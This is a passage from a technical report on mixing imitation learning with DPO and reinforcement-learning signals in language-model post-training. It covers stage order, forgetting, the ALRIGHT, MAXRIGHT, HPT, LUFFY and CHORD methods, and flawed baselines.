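$$\Delta\theta\approx-(\eta_1T_1\,g_1+\eta_2T_2\,g_2)$$

A weighted sum with weights $\eta_1T_1$ and $\eta_2T_2$ would produce the same change. Doubling either the learning rate or the number of steps in the imitation stage therefore works like doubling $\alpha$, and the order of the stages hardly matters.

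When the stages are longer, the gradient in the second stage depends on where the first stage ended. The table uses the fully opposed wine dispute again, in which every demonstration shows the essay and every rater prefers the short answer. The model starts undecided, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the DPO stage uses its starting model as the reference. The first column is the learning rate times the number of steps, both of which are the same in the two stages.

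| Learning rate × steps | Short answer's probability after imitation, then DPO | After DPO, then imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 11% |
| 100 | 47% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 0.1% |

When the stages are short, the essay wins in either order, because a small $\beta$ makes the DPO gradient small. The last stage wins if the stages are long. Training on both losses at once with equal weights would settle at 5.7%, however long it ran.

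Imitation also overwrites DPO faster than DPO overwrites imitation. After a DPO stage of size 1,000, an imitation stage of size 23 makes the two answers equally likely. After an imitation stage of size 1,000, it takes a DPO stage of size 168 to do the same. These figures assume plain gradient descent. Adam-family optimizers rescale each step, which cancels much of the effect of a small $\beta$ within a stage.

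### A gap that longer training does not close

Fernando and colleagues proved that training in sequence can fail however long it runs. Their theorem covers $T$ steps of DPO followed by $T$ steps of imitation. It uses their feature-based model from the first section, with features of bounded size. Under these conditions there exist a preference dataset and a set of demonstrations for which, at any mixing weight $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1,

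$$\mathbb{E}\big[G_\alpha(\theta_{\text{seq}})\big]\ge c>0\quad\text{for every sufficiently large }T$$

Here $G_\alpha$ is the optimality gap from the first section, and $c$ doesn't shrink as $T$ grows.

The proof needs only one parameter, one preference pair and one demonstration, which belong to different prompts. The two losses are

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=\ln\big(1+e^{5+\theta/2}\big),\qquad L_{\text{NLL}}=\ln\big(1+e^{-\theta/2}\big)$$

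DPO lowers $\theta$ and imitation raises it. The equally weighted average of the two losses is lowest at $\theta=-5$. Training starts at $\theta=0$, and a long DPO stage takes $\theta$ below −10. The imitation gradient is near its maximum there, so the imitation stage moves $\theta$ up by at least as much as DPO moved it down. $\theta$ ends at or above 0, where the average loss is more than 0.25 above its minimum. Longer stages increase this gap. If the learning rate times the number of steps is 1,000 in each stage, $\theta$ ends near 11 and the gap is about 2.6.

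The theorem establishes only that such datasets exist. If the demonstration in this example had also favoured a lower $\theta$, both stages would have moved $\theta$ in the same direction and there would have been no gap. The result also depends on giving the two stages equal length. In this run, $\theta$ passes −5 on its way up, so an imitation stage of length 32 instead of 1,000 would have stopped there, at the best compromise. In a model with billions of parameters, the path between the two stages' solutions need not pass through a good compromise.

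When DPO comes last, its reference model partly protects what the model learned in the first stage. Fernando and colleagues argue that this can't prevent forgetting, because the demonstrations and the preference pairs contain different prompts. The DPO loss compares the model with its reference only on the answers in the preference pairs.

### ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT

Fernando and colleagues propose two ways to alternate between the losses. In ALRIGHT, a weighted coin flip before each step picks the loss: imitation with probability $\alpha$, preference with probability $1-\alpha$. The average update is then the gradient of the weighted sum, so ALRIGHT is a noisier way of minimising that sum. For the same kind of model, with a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, they proved that on any datasets

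$$\mathbb{E}\big[G_\alpha(\theta_{\text{ALRIGHT}})\big]=O\!\left(\frac{\log T}{\sqrt T}\right)$$

Going from 10,000 steps to a million reduces this bound by a factor of about 6.7. The proof relies on both losses being convex, so it doesn't cover a full network.

In the wine dispute, ALRIGHT with a fair coin therefore approaches the same 5.7% for the short answer as equal weights do.

MAXRIGHT picks the loss that is further from its own optimum. It trains on imitation whenever

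$$\alpha\,\big(L_{\text{NLL}}-L_{\text{NLL}}^{*}\big)>(1-\alpha)\,\big(L_{\text{DPO}}-L_{\text{DPO}}^{*}\big)$$

and on preference otherwise. The starred values are the lowest achievable losses, which the researchers estimate by first training on each loss alone. MAXRIGHT therefore balances the sizes of the losses instead of their gradients, which can change the winner. In the wine dispute with a neutral reference model and $\alpha=0.5$, the two sides are equal when each answer has probability 50%, whatever $\beta$ is. Summing the imitation loss over a long answer would still tilt the comparison towards imitation.

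Checking both losses at every step is slow, so the practical version checks them every ten steps and reuses the last value of whichever loss is not being trained on. With checks only every 1,000 steps, training swung back and forth between the two objectives, much as sequential training does.

The reason to alternate rather than train on an ordinary weighted sum is to save time and memory. Fernando and colleagues' joint training took up to 58% longer than training in sequence, because each step processed both kinds of data and held both computations in memory. Computing the two gradients one after the other and adding them before the update would save most of the extra memory, but it wouldn't save the time.

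### Results on Llama-3-8B

The largest test used Llama-3-8B. The demonstrations came from Alpaca-GPT4, a set of instructions with answers by GPT-4, and the preference pairs came from a version of Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. Sequential training ran imitation first and then DPO, splitting four epochs between them 3 to 1, 2 to 2 or 1 to 3. The joint and alternating methods used the corresponding values of $\alpha$. GPT-4-Turbo compared each model's answers with the chosen answers in the preference test set. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

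| Method | Win rate, α = 0.75 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.25 | MMLU, α = 0.75 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence | 57.2 | 65.6 | 59.4 | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| Weighted sum | 81.9 | 84.2 | 88.4 | 73.5 | 73.4 | 72.3 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 | 74.7 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6 | 86.1 | 83.8 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 74.2 |

Training in sequence had a win rate at least 16 points below the other three methods at every setting, while MMLU scores barely varied. None of the other three was clearly best. Shifting weight towards preference raised the weighted sum's win rate, lowered MAXRIGHT's and had no consistent effect on ALRIGHT's. The choice between sequential and simultaneous training therefore mattered more than the weight.

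The sequential models probably did so badly on a preference test, even though their last stage was preference training, because the judge rewarded the style of the demonstrations. When asked what goes in a tackle box, the sequential model in the paper's samples began "Lures for fish. And stuff. Hooks. And maybe a worm." The other models gave the full, orderly answers typical of GPT-4. The chosen answers in the preference data are often casual and sometimes poor, and one recommends punishing children who don't cooperate. If DPO replaced GPT-4's style with the style of this data, the last stage did win, and a GPT-4 judge marked the model down for it.

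Loss measurements on Pythia-1B, a smaller model, support this reading. Sequential models favoured imitation even when five epochs of DPO were followed by only one of imitation. When imitation came first, they had a lower DPO loss than models trained jointly or in alternation, but generally a higher imitation loss.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The sequential runs used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ in both stages and varied only the number of epochs, so they don't show whether a lower rate in the last stage would have preserved more of what the model learned in the first. The joint and alternating methods stopped once they reached a target derived partly from an earlier ALRIGHT run, while the sequential runs had no stopping rule. All the models trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The comparison used only two datasets and one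 automatic judge. The theorem puts imitation last, whereas the Llama experiment puts DPO last, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem directly.

### Preferences that survive a later stage

A more controlled experiment gave a different result for DPO as a last stage. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. The share of Democratic answers in the training data ranged from 0% to 100% across the copies. The resulting models ranged from always siding with Republicans to siding with Democrats 99% of the time. The researchers then trained each copy again on each of the eleven mixtures.

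A second round of imitation overrode the first. Every starting model became neutral when Democratic answers made up between 40% and 60% of the new data. But after DPO on a balanced mixture, the models stayed close to their earlier preferences, and making a strongly partisan model neutral required a clear majority of opposing answers.

The formulas from earlier sections predict this difference. Imitation's target doesn't depend on the starting point, but DPO's target is relative to the reference model's odds. If the preference data are evenly split, DPO leaves those odds where the first stage set them. A final DPO stage therefore wins only to the extent that its data favor one response over the other.

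Online reinforcement learning was even less effective at removing a preference. On some paths that included GRPO, which scores several sampled answers against one another, no mixture could make certain models neutral. Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that when nearly all the samples choose the same option, their rewards hardly differ, so the model gets little signal. DPO makes models more confident in one answer, which may explain why running DPO before GRPO preserved the starting preference most strongly.

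An overridden preference can still affect how easily further training reverses a model's answers, so two models can give similar answers after the last stage and still differ in this respect. The researchers fine-tuned finished models on the opposite party's answers and counted how many answers changed sides. Among Democratic-leaning models trained in three stages, 83% of the Democratic answers flipped if the first stage had been Republican, but only 28% if it had been Democratic.

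A second DPO stage also only partly overwrites the first. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* trained for harmlessness and then helpfulness, and also in the reverse order. Later helpfulness training reduced the average harmlessness margin by 24%, whereas later harmlessness training reduced the helpfulness margin by 69%. In both orders, the model still ranked more than half of the first objective's pairs correctly relative to the base model.

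### How much each stage erases

Other studies measure forgetting against the model's abilities before post-training. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compares almost 30 post-trained models with their starting checkpoints, question by question. It counts the questions that a model answered correctly before post-training and incorrectly afterwards, because gains on other questions can offset these losses in an average score. It also subtracts the changes expected from guessing. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, about 2% of all questions would change from correct to incorrect through guessing alone.

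Instruction tuning improved mathematics but caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Harmon and colleagues conclude that training in sequence doesn't automatically erode what a model learned in pretraining. They class the forgetting in Fernando and colleagues' study as low, at about 2% on MMLU. But factual knowledge is a poor test of which training signal won, since Fernando and colleagues' models had similar MMLU scores and very different win rates.

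*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) measured a wider range of behaviour, including refusals, answer length, tool use and consistency over several turns, in seven models of up to 80 billion parameters trained on legal and medical data. Imitation of instruction data lowered the average score by 12.7%, while DPO lowered it by 2.4 to 2.7%, including in a control experiment that matched the training conditions. Imitation caused the larger drop even though the preference dataset had about twice as many examples.

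When DPO followed imitation, it reversed part of the drift. Llama models were 13.5% below their starting point on instruction following after imitation, but only 1.7% below it after DPO. Thede and colleagues treat this as recovery, which is fair if the lost behaviour was useful. If a developer had wanted the new behaviour, such as the much shorter answers that imitation produced, the same change would count as forgetting the demonstrations.

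The study also found that models with smaller LoRA matrices forgot less but learned less about law. Fernando and colleagues used LoRA, so full fine-tuning might make each stage overwrite the previous one more thoroughly than their experiments suggest.

When the two signals agree, the order of stages has little effect. Feng and Yang tested this with GPT-2 (124 million parameters) in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*. The task was to decide whether two questions meant the same thing. Each preference pair set the correct label against the incorrect one, so it contained the same information as the demonstration.

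| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| 3 epochs of imitation, then DPO | 89.77% |
| 9 epochs of imitation, then DPO | 90.05% |

Scores differ by at most 0.6 points across the versions, and Feng and Yang ran each version once. Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning lowered scores by more, 1.6 to 2.2 points. They also trained the model to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, where DPO's best gain over imitation was about as large as the standard deviation between random seeds. The study shows that DPO can work without a first stage of imitation when the task has only two possible answers, but it offers no evidence about conflict between imitation and preference signals.

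### Why preferences usually come last

On open-ended tasks, a model that has never seen a good answer may almost never produce one. In the usual order, as *Large Language Model Post-Training* describes it, imitation makes useful behaviour available, and preference training then re-ranks the behaviours the model can already produce. Reinforcement learning especially depends on the imitation stage, because it can reward only answers that the model samples. DPO also usually takes its reference model from that stage.

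The reverse order risks losing more. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that switching from reinforcement learning to imitation causes substantial degradation. The paper suggests that the larger parameter changes from imitation may overwrite the smaller ones from reinforcement learning, and that the result might reverse if reinforcement learning made the larger updates. If so, a lower learning rate for the imitation stage might reduce the degradation.

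Putting imitation first doesn't guarantee a good result. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) cites evidence that imitation followed by reinforcement learning works better than either alone. It also cites a warning from Meta's Llama 4 report that too much imitation can constrain the reinforcement learning that follows. In Pang and colleagues' maths experiment, imitating correct solutions before plain DPO gave a slightly lower score than DPO alone.

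Some developers depart from the two-stage order. Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* that modern reasoning models commonly alternate between the two kinds of training. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model with no separate imitation stage. Its developers mixed instruction-style examples into continued pretraining, then ran two stages of DPO followed by reinforcement learning. They expected this to reduce the mismatch between the demonstrations and the data in later stages.

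## Mixing demonstrations into online reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it has just written, rather than from a fixed set as in most of the examples so far. A reward can therefore make an answer more common only if the model already produces it occasionally. Suppose a model solves a maths problem once in a thousand attempts, and GRPO samples eight answers each time the problem comes up. All eight fail 99.2% of the time, which leaves GRPO no difference in reward to learn from, whereas a demonstration provides a gradient every time.

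In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on a hard set of maths problems. With reinforcement learning alone, the reward ended at zero. When they trained the model on demonstrations alongside its own answers, the reward rose steadily.

### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

An early mixture used imitation for a different purpose, to limit the loss of abilities during reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a reward model fitted to human comparisons. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues report that this made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Adding an imitation loss on ordinary pretraining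 text, with a coefficient of 27.8, reversed much of the decline. They also tried raising the KL penalty instead, but this lowered the reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

The KL penalty compares the model with its reference only on answers to the training prompts, whereas pretraining text also covers tasks that those prompts leave out. Adding this text therefore protected other abilities that depend on the same parameters, rather than counteracting the raters' preferences about particular answers.

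### One objective with two terms

*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* starts from an objective that contains both signals. With α as the imitation weight and $\pi_{\text{demo}}$ as the distribution of the demonstrators' answers, training maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{demo}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The divergence is the demonstrators' average log-probability for their own answers minus the model's. Only the model's part depends on the parameters, so reducing the divergence is the same as minimising the imitation loss. The gradient is

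$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{demo}}}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The second average can also be computed from the model's own samples by weighting each one by $\pi_{\text{demo}}/\pi_\theta$. Each answer's total weight is then proportional to $r+\alpha\,\pi_{\text{demo}}/\pi_\theta$, as if the demonstrations had added a bonus to its reward. The paper concludes that a model can be trained on both signals "within one loss without intrinsic conflict".

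But any two losses can be added together, even if they favor opposite behavior. In the wine dispute, suppose the short answer earns a reward of 1 and the essay 0, but every demonstration shows the essay. If the short answer has probability $s$, the objective is $s+\alpha\ln(1-s)$ plus a constant. For any α below 1, it is highest at $s=1-\alpha$. The two answers are equally likely at α = 0.5, and the essay takes all the probability at α = 1 or above. The two gradients point in opposite directions at every value of $s$, so the mixing weight α still determines which answer is more likely.

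The paper also suggests treating the gradients of different methods as noisy measurements of one true gradient and taking their weighted average to get a more accurate estimate. This works when the gradients all estimate the same quantity. In the wine dispute, however, the imitation gradient points away from the optimum whenever $s$ is below $1-\alpha$, and more data would not correct this.

The conclusion fits the paper's own experiments better, where the demonstrations were maths solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. A model that matched the demonstrators exactly would earn the full reward with zero divergence, so both terms can reach their best values together. The signals may still conflict during training, or over properties the checker ignores, such as length.

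### Switching when the model's own answers fail

The paper's method, Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), uses only one signal for each question. The model samples eight answers. If the share of correct answers is at or below a threshold, the model imitates the demonstration. Otherwise, it learns from its own answers by reinforcement learning. The threshold was zero for the Qwen models and two out of eight for Llama-3.1-8B.

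With a threshold of zero, imitation acts only when the reward provides no gradient, so the reward has priority, as it does in GTA and CGL. The switch also behaves like a weight that fades as the model improves. If the model solves a question 10% of the time, all eight attempts fail on 43% of visits, compared with 6% at a 30% solve rate and 0.4% at 50%.

HPT brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to an average of 52.7 on six maths benchmarks, compared with 46.5 for imitation followed by GRPO. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 41.9, compared with 36.9 for imitation alone, its strongest baseline. Raising the smaller model's threshold to one or two correct answers out of eight increased imitation but lowered its score to 38.7 or 39.0. No run in the comparison added the two losses with a tuned fixed weight.

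When all eight samples fail, HPT trains the model to imitate the demonstration, which assumes that the demonstration would have earned the reward. In the wine dispute it would not, because the demonstration is an essay and the short answer is rewarded. If the short answer has probability 1%, all eight samples are essays 92% of the time, and the model then imitates another essay. At 50%, that happens once in 256 visits. A rewarded answer that starts out rare may therefore never win.

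### Scoring demonstrations alongside the model's answers

LUFFY, the method of Yan and colleagues, puts one demonstration into the same group as seven of the model's own answers. Each answer's score, or advantage, is its reward minus the group's average. If the demonstration is correct and so are $k$ of the seven samples, the demonstration's advantage is

$$1-\frac{1+k}{8}=\frac{7-k}{8}$$

This is 0.875 when the model fails every time, 0.375 when it succeeds four times, and zero when it always succeeds, so imitation fades gradually as the model succeeds more often.

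The reward scores a demonstration in the same way as the model's own answers. If the demonstration gets a reward of 0 and $k$ of the model's answers get 1, the demonstration's advantage is $-k/8$, and training makes it less likely. In the wine dispute, training with LUFFY would therefore favor the raters' preference over the demonstration as soon as the model sampled a short answer.

LUFFY also changes how strongly each demonstrated token counts. When answers come from another source, the usual correction divides the model's probability for a token by the source's. Yan and colleagues set the source's probability to 1, so the gradient is multiplied by the model's probability $p$. Training then reinforced demonstrated tokens that were already likely but had little effect on unlikely ones, and the model's answers quickly lost variety. Replacing $p$ with $p/(p+0.1)$ in the objective gives unlikely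 tokens more influence. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which uses LUFFY as a baseline, chose the same constant after testing 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2.

Without this reshaping, the method was ahead of plain reinforcement learning early in training but ended at about the same level. With it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.1 on the six maths benchmarks, compared with 45.5 for reinforcement learning alone and 40.1 for reinforcement learning with an ordinary imitation loss added. On three tests outside mathematics, LUFFY scored 57.8, about the same as reinforcement learning alone, while the added loss scored 46.0. The added loss was tested with a single fixed weight, so LUFFY's ten-point lead over it on maths may partly reflect a poor choice of weight.

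### Weights that change over time and between tokens

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, worked with models that already followed instructions and had a settled style. Their method, CHORD, minimises

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{GRPO}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{NLL}}$$

In one version, the imitation weight α (μ in the paper) falls from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps on maths, or the first 30 on tool use. Imitation training followed by reinforcement learning is the special case in which α drops from 1 to 0 in a single step. In the other version, α stays at 0.1 and each token's imitation loss is multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero when the model gives the token a probability near 0 or 1.

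The table compares the resulting pull on a demonstrated token's logit before any overall weight or advantage is applied. It treats CHORD's factor as constant within each step.

| Token's probability | Plain imitation | LUFFY without reshaping | LUFFY | CHORD per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.225 | 0.081 |
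| 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.069 | 0.125 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

LUFFY pulls hardest on tokens with a probability of about 8%, and CHORD on those at about 33%.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on calling software tools, using demonstrations from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Tool use |
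|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 77.1 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 76.1 |
| LUFFY | 52.8 | 16.6 | 14.3 | 76.1 |
| CHORD, falling weight | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 77.6 |
| CHORD, per-token weight | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 78.5 |

Every fixed weight without the per-token factor did worse in training than the falling weight. Large fixed weights could end up below reinforcement learning alone, and a weight of 0.02 did not significantly improve on it. The per-token factor is never more than 0.25, so CHORD's fixed α of 0.1 is at most about as strong as a plain weight of 0.027. A weight that low did little when it applied to all tokens equally, which suggests that CHORD's gain comes from the choice of tokens and not just from weaker imitation.

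Other ways of choosing tokens gave mixed results. Emphasising the least probable tokens lowered the tool-use score to 73.4, and in a shorter maths run it lowered the AMC score to 34.4, compared with 55.0 for reinforcement learning alone. Training only on the 5% of tokens where the model was most uncertain did well, beating CHORD's own factor on AIME 2024 by 17.2 to 14.0. The researchers also tried setting the imitation weight to a threshold minus the average reward, with a minimum of zero. This scored 78.1 on tool use with a threshold of 0.5 but 75.6 with 0.7, so the threshold has to be tuned instead of the weight.

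The length of the maths answers shows which signal shaped the model's style. The original model's answers averaged 659 tokens, and the demonstrations averaged 6,132. Reinforcement learning alone produced answers of 1,423 tokens. Training with the falling imitation weight produced answers of 6,081 tokens, so the demonstrators' style prevailed even though the weight had dropped to 0.05. The per-token version ended at 2,444 tokens. Zhang and colleagues also found that a base model, which has no settled style, improved steadily under a fixed weight of 0.1, while the instruction-tuned model was unstable.

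A weaker demonstrator can be more useful if its style is closer to that of the model being trained. When the tool-use demonstrations came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct instead of DeepSeek-R1, the score for imitation followed by reinforcement learning rose from 76.1 to 77.7. The per-token version's score barely changed, at 78.3.

SRFT sets its weights by entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes SRFT's loss as a sum of four terms: imitation of the demonstrations, reinforcement learning on the demonstrations, reinforcement learning on the model's correct answers, and reinforcement learning on its incorrect answers. All but the last are weighted by entropy. Zhang and colleagues object that SRFT weights all the tokens in a demonstration alike and so can't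 separate the useful ones from the rest. In their tool-use test, SRFT scored 73.6, below reinforcement learning alone.

The SRFT paper reports a maths average of 53.2 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The HPT paper reports 44.2 for a reimplementation of SRFT made without the official code. This nine-point gap is larger than most of the differences between the mixing rules.

### A preference loss inside reinforcement learning

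Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *CLORE*, added a DPO loss to reinforcement learning instead of an imitation loss. They wanted a model to reach correct answers with less rambling. A small editing model takes the solutions that were correct and deletes repetition, gibberish, and any reasoning that continues after the answer. Reinforcement learning then trains on the edited solutions, while a DPO loss without a reference model compares each edited solution with its original:

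$$L=L_{\text{RL}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{DPO}}$$

Here λ multiplies the preference loss, so it is not the mixing weight α.

The paper describes the edited solution as the preferred one, but its formula and theoretical appendix both treat the original as the chosen answer. Under the formula, the two terms conflict, because the reinforcement-learning term raises the probability of the shorter, edited solution, much as imitation would, while the DPO term keeps the model closer to what it originally wrote.

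The ablation results fit the formula. With λ = 0, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave the shortest answers but was less accurate on most benchmarks. With λ = 0.2, its answers were longer than with λ = 0.05, with no consistent gain in accuracy. So λ = 0.05 was the best compromise of the three, although testing three values on one model isn't enough to find the optimum.

Adding CLORE to GRPO shortened this model's answers by about 20% on average over five maths benchmarks and barely changed average accuracy, which went from 52.2% to 52.3%. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, answers became 38% shorter and accuracy rose from 43.8% to 45.7%.

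### Faulty baselines

Most reported gains from mixing are measured against a baseline of imitation followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that software bugs had weakened this baseline in several papers.

The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. To save memory, training code often splits a batch into pieces and adds up their gradients before updating the model. When the optimizer ran on the CPU, DeepSpeed passed it only the first piece's gradients. A smaller bug in the OpenRLHF library averaged the loss within each piece and then across pieces, so tokens in pieces with less text counted for more. Fixing both bugs raised an imitation-only model's average score on six tests from 48.3 to 54.0, with most of the gain coming from the DeepSpeed fix. The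 mixed methods ran on different software, so the DeepSpeed bug lowered only the baseline scores they were compared with.

The table gives averages on the six maths benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The scores for LUFFY, HPT and SRFT are the published ones.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| Imitation, as reported by Yan and colleagues | 44.1 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning, as reported by Yan and colleagues | 48.2 |
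| LUFFY | 50.1 |
| HPT | 52.7 |
| SRFT | 53.2 |
| Imitation, corrected | 52.2 |
| Corrected imitation, then 50 steps of reinforcement learning | 55.6 |
| Corrected imitation, then 500 steps of reinforcement learning | 57.0 |

Corrected imitation alone beats LUFFY, and adding reinforcement learning afterwards beats every mixed method. The gap is much larger for Llama-3.1-8B, which was weak at mathematics before training. It averaged 43.7 on five benchmarks with imitation followed by reinforcement learning, 33.9 with imitation alone, and 21.5 with the best mixed method. After imitation, the model began reinforcement learning with about 60% of the available reward, whereas under the mixed methods it started near zero and had to learn the mathematics while most of its own samples failed.

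SRFT's baseline had a different weakness, a learning rate for imitation that was ten times lower than usual. When Limozin and colleagues used more common settings, SRFT's lead over imitation alone shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1, though on a slightly different set of tests.

Comparisons also differ in what they hold equal. *GAC* (2026) gives every method about 1.2 billion tokens, although the gradient-surgery methods among its baselines need two backward passes per batch. Limozin and colleagues instead estimated the number of arithmetic operations. Imitation followed by 50 steps of reinforcement learning took $3.6\times10^{19}$, compared with $6.7\times10^{19}$ for LUFFY, so the better result also required less computation.

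The study reran only two mixed methods, LUFFY and one other, once each. Its LUFFY run scored 46.3, nearly four points below the published figure. It took the scores for HPT and SRFT from their papers. On three tests outside mathematics, SRFT's published average of 62.5 still exceeds the 59.9 for training in sequence. No one tested a mixed method that starts from a properly trained imitation model, which might do even better.

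The faults may also affect other results. Zhang and colleagues used LLaMA-Factory for imitation, which shares the averaging fault and can be affected by the DeepSpeed one. This makes CHORD's lead over sequential training on maths uncertain. That lead ranges from 0.9 to 4.1 points across CHORD's two versions and the three competitions. In their experiment merging separately trained models, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues also list 44.1 for imitation, which suggests that they used the same weakened model.

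Sequential training succeeded here, but Fernando and colleagues' sequential models trailed by at least 16 points. In their data, the preference pairs taught a different style from the demonstrations, so the last stage could overwrite the style learned earlier. In the maths experiments, a correct answer earns the reward whatever its style. Reinforcement learning shortened the Qwen model's answers from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700, but the reward did not favour undoing the reasoning that the demonstrations had taught.

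### Rewards based on human preferences

Apart from InstructGPT, almost all of these results come from training with rewards that check correctness. The maths demonstrations in the LUFFY, HPT and SRFT experiments had also passed such a check before training began. A model that never samples a good answer needs demonstrations under any reward. But the ranking of the mixing rules may not hold for rewards based on human preferences, because raters can prefer the model's own answer to the demonstration.

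Some of the rules also depend on the reward having a fixed zero. HPT counts failures, and CHORD's adaptive weight subtracts the average reward from a threshold. A reward model fitted to comparisons has no fixed zero, because comparisons determine only the gaps between rewards. A threshold that indicates failure on one prompt might therefore not indicate it on the next. LUFFY's advantage would still work with such a reward model, because it uses only differences within a group. But it would follow the reward model even where that model wrongly gives a good demonstration a low reward, which could happen because demonstrations written by someone else may be unlike the answers the reward model was trained on.

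In one test, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, using another language model as the judge instead of a correctness check. Reinforcement learning alone scored 76.8, CHORD with the falling weight 80.6, and CHORD with the per-token weight 81.3. The two versions of CHORD also produced longer answers, at 1,395 and 1,128 tokens respectively, compared with 685 for reinforcement learning alone, although the demonstrations averaged only 550. Longer answers can meet more of a judge's criteria, so part of the gain may come from length, and doctors or patients might rate the answers differently.

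## Weighting each signal by how far its source is trusted

Few of the mechanisms described so far depend on whether the demonstrators or the raters are more likely to be right. A developer who wants the more trustworthy source to win has to weight each signal by how much they trust its source. One way is to treat demonstrations and preference judgements as noisy evidence about a single hidden reward, and look for the reward that best explains both.

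### One model for both kinds of evidence

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every piece of human feedback as a choice from a set of options. A rater chooses between the two answers shown, and a demonstrator chooses among all the answers they could have written. People tend to pick options with a high reward but sometimes make mistakes. The probability that someone picks option $c$ from the set $C$ is

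$$P(c\mid r,C)=\frac{\exp(\kappa\,r(c))}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp(\kappa\,r(c'))}$$

The number $\kappa$ is the person's reliability. The paper calls it β, but this report uses β for the tie to the reference model. Someone with $\kappa=0$ chooses at random, and someone with a very high $\kappa$ almost always picks the best option. With two options and $\kappa=1$, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

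If the choices are independent once the reward is given, their probabilities multiply. With reliability $\kappa_D$ for the demonstrators and $\kappa_P$ for the raters, the joint likelihood is

$$P(\text{data}\mid r)=\prod_{\text{demonstrations}}\frac{\exp(\kappa_D\,r(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\kappa_D\,r(y'))}\;\times\prod_{\text{pairs}}\sigma\big(\kappa_P\,[r(y_w)-r(y_l)]\big)$$

### Ten demonstrations against thirty judgements

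Suppose that only the essay (A) and the short answer (B) exist, that 10 demonstrators all wrote A, and that 30 raters all preferred B. Let $r$ be the reward of B minus that of A. The log-likelihood is

$$10\ln\sigma(-\kappa_D r)+30\ln\sigma(\kappa_P r)$$

and it is highest where $10\,\kappa_D\,\sigma(\kappa_D r)=30\,\kappa_P\,\sigma(-\kappa_P r)$. When both reliabilities are 1, this gives $\sigma(r)=30/40$, so the gap is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10 in favour of B.

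| Demonstrators' reliability | Raters' reliability | Reward gap in favour of B | Predicted share of raters choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.29 | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.99 | 88% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.55 | 75% |

Doubling the demonstrators' reliability cuts the gap to 0.29, only slightly more than its standard error of about 0.25. Doubling the number of demonstrations instead cuts it to 0.41. The two answers tie when the number of demonstrations times $\kappa_D$ equals the number of judgements times $\kappa_P$, so sample counts and assumed reliability both act as weights.

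The developer still has to decide how the model should use this estimated reward. A model that always gives the answer with the higher reward gives B in every row except the third, even where B's reward is only slightly higher.

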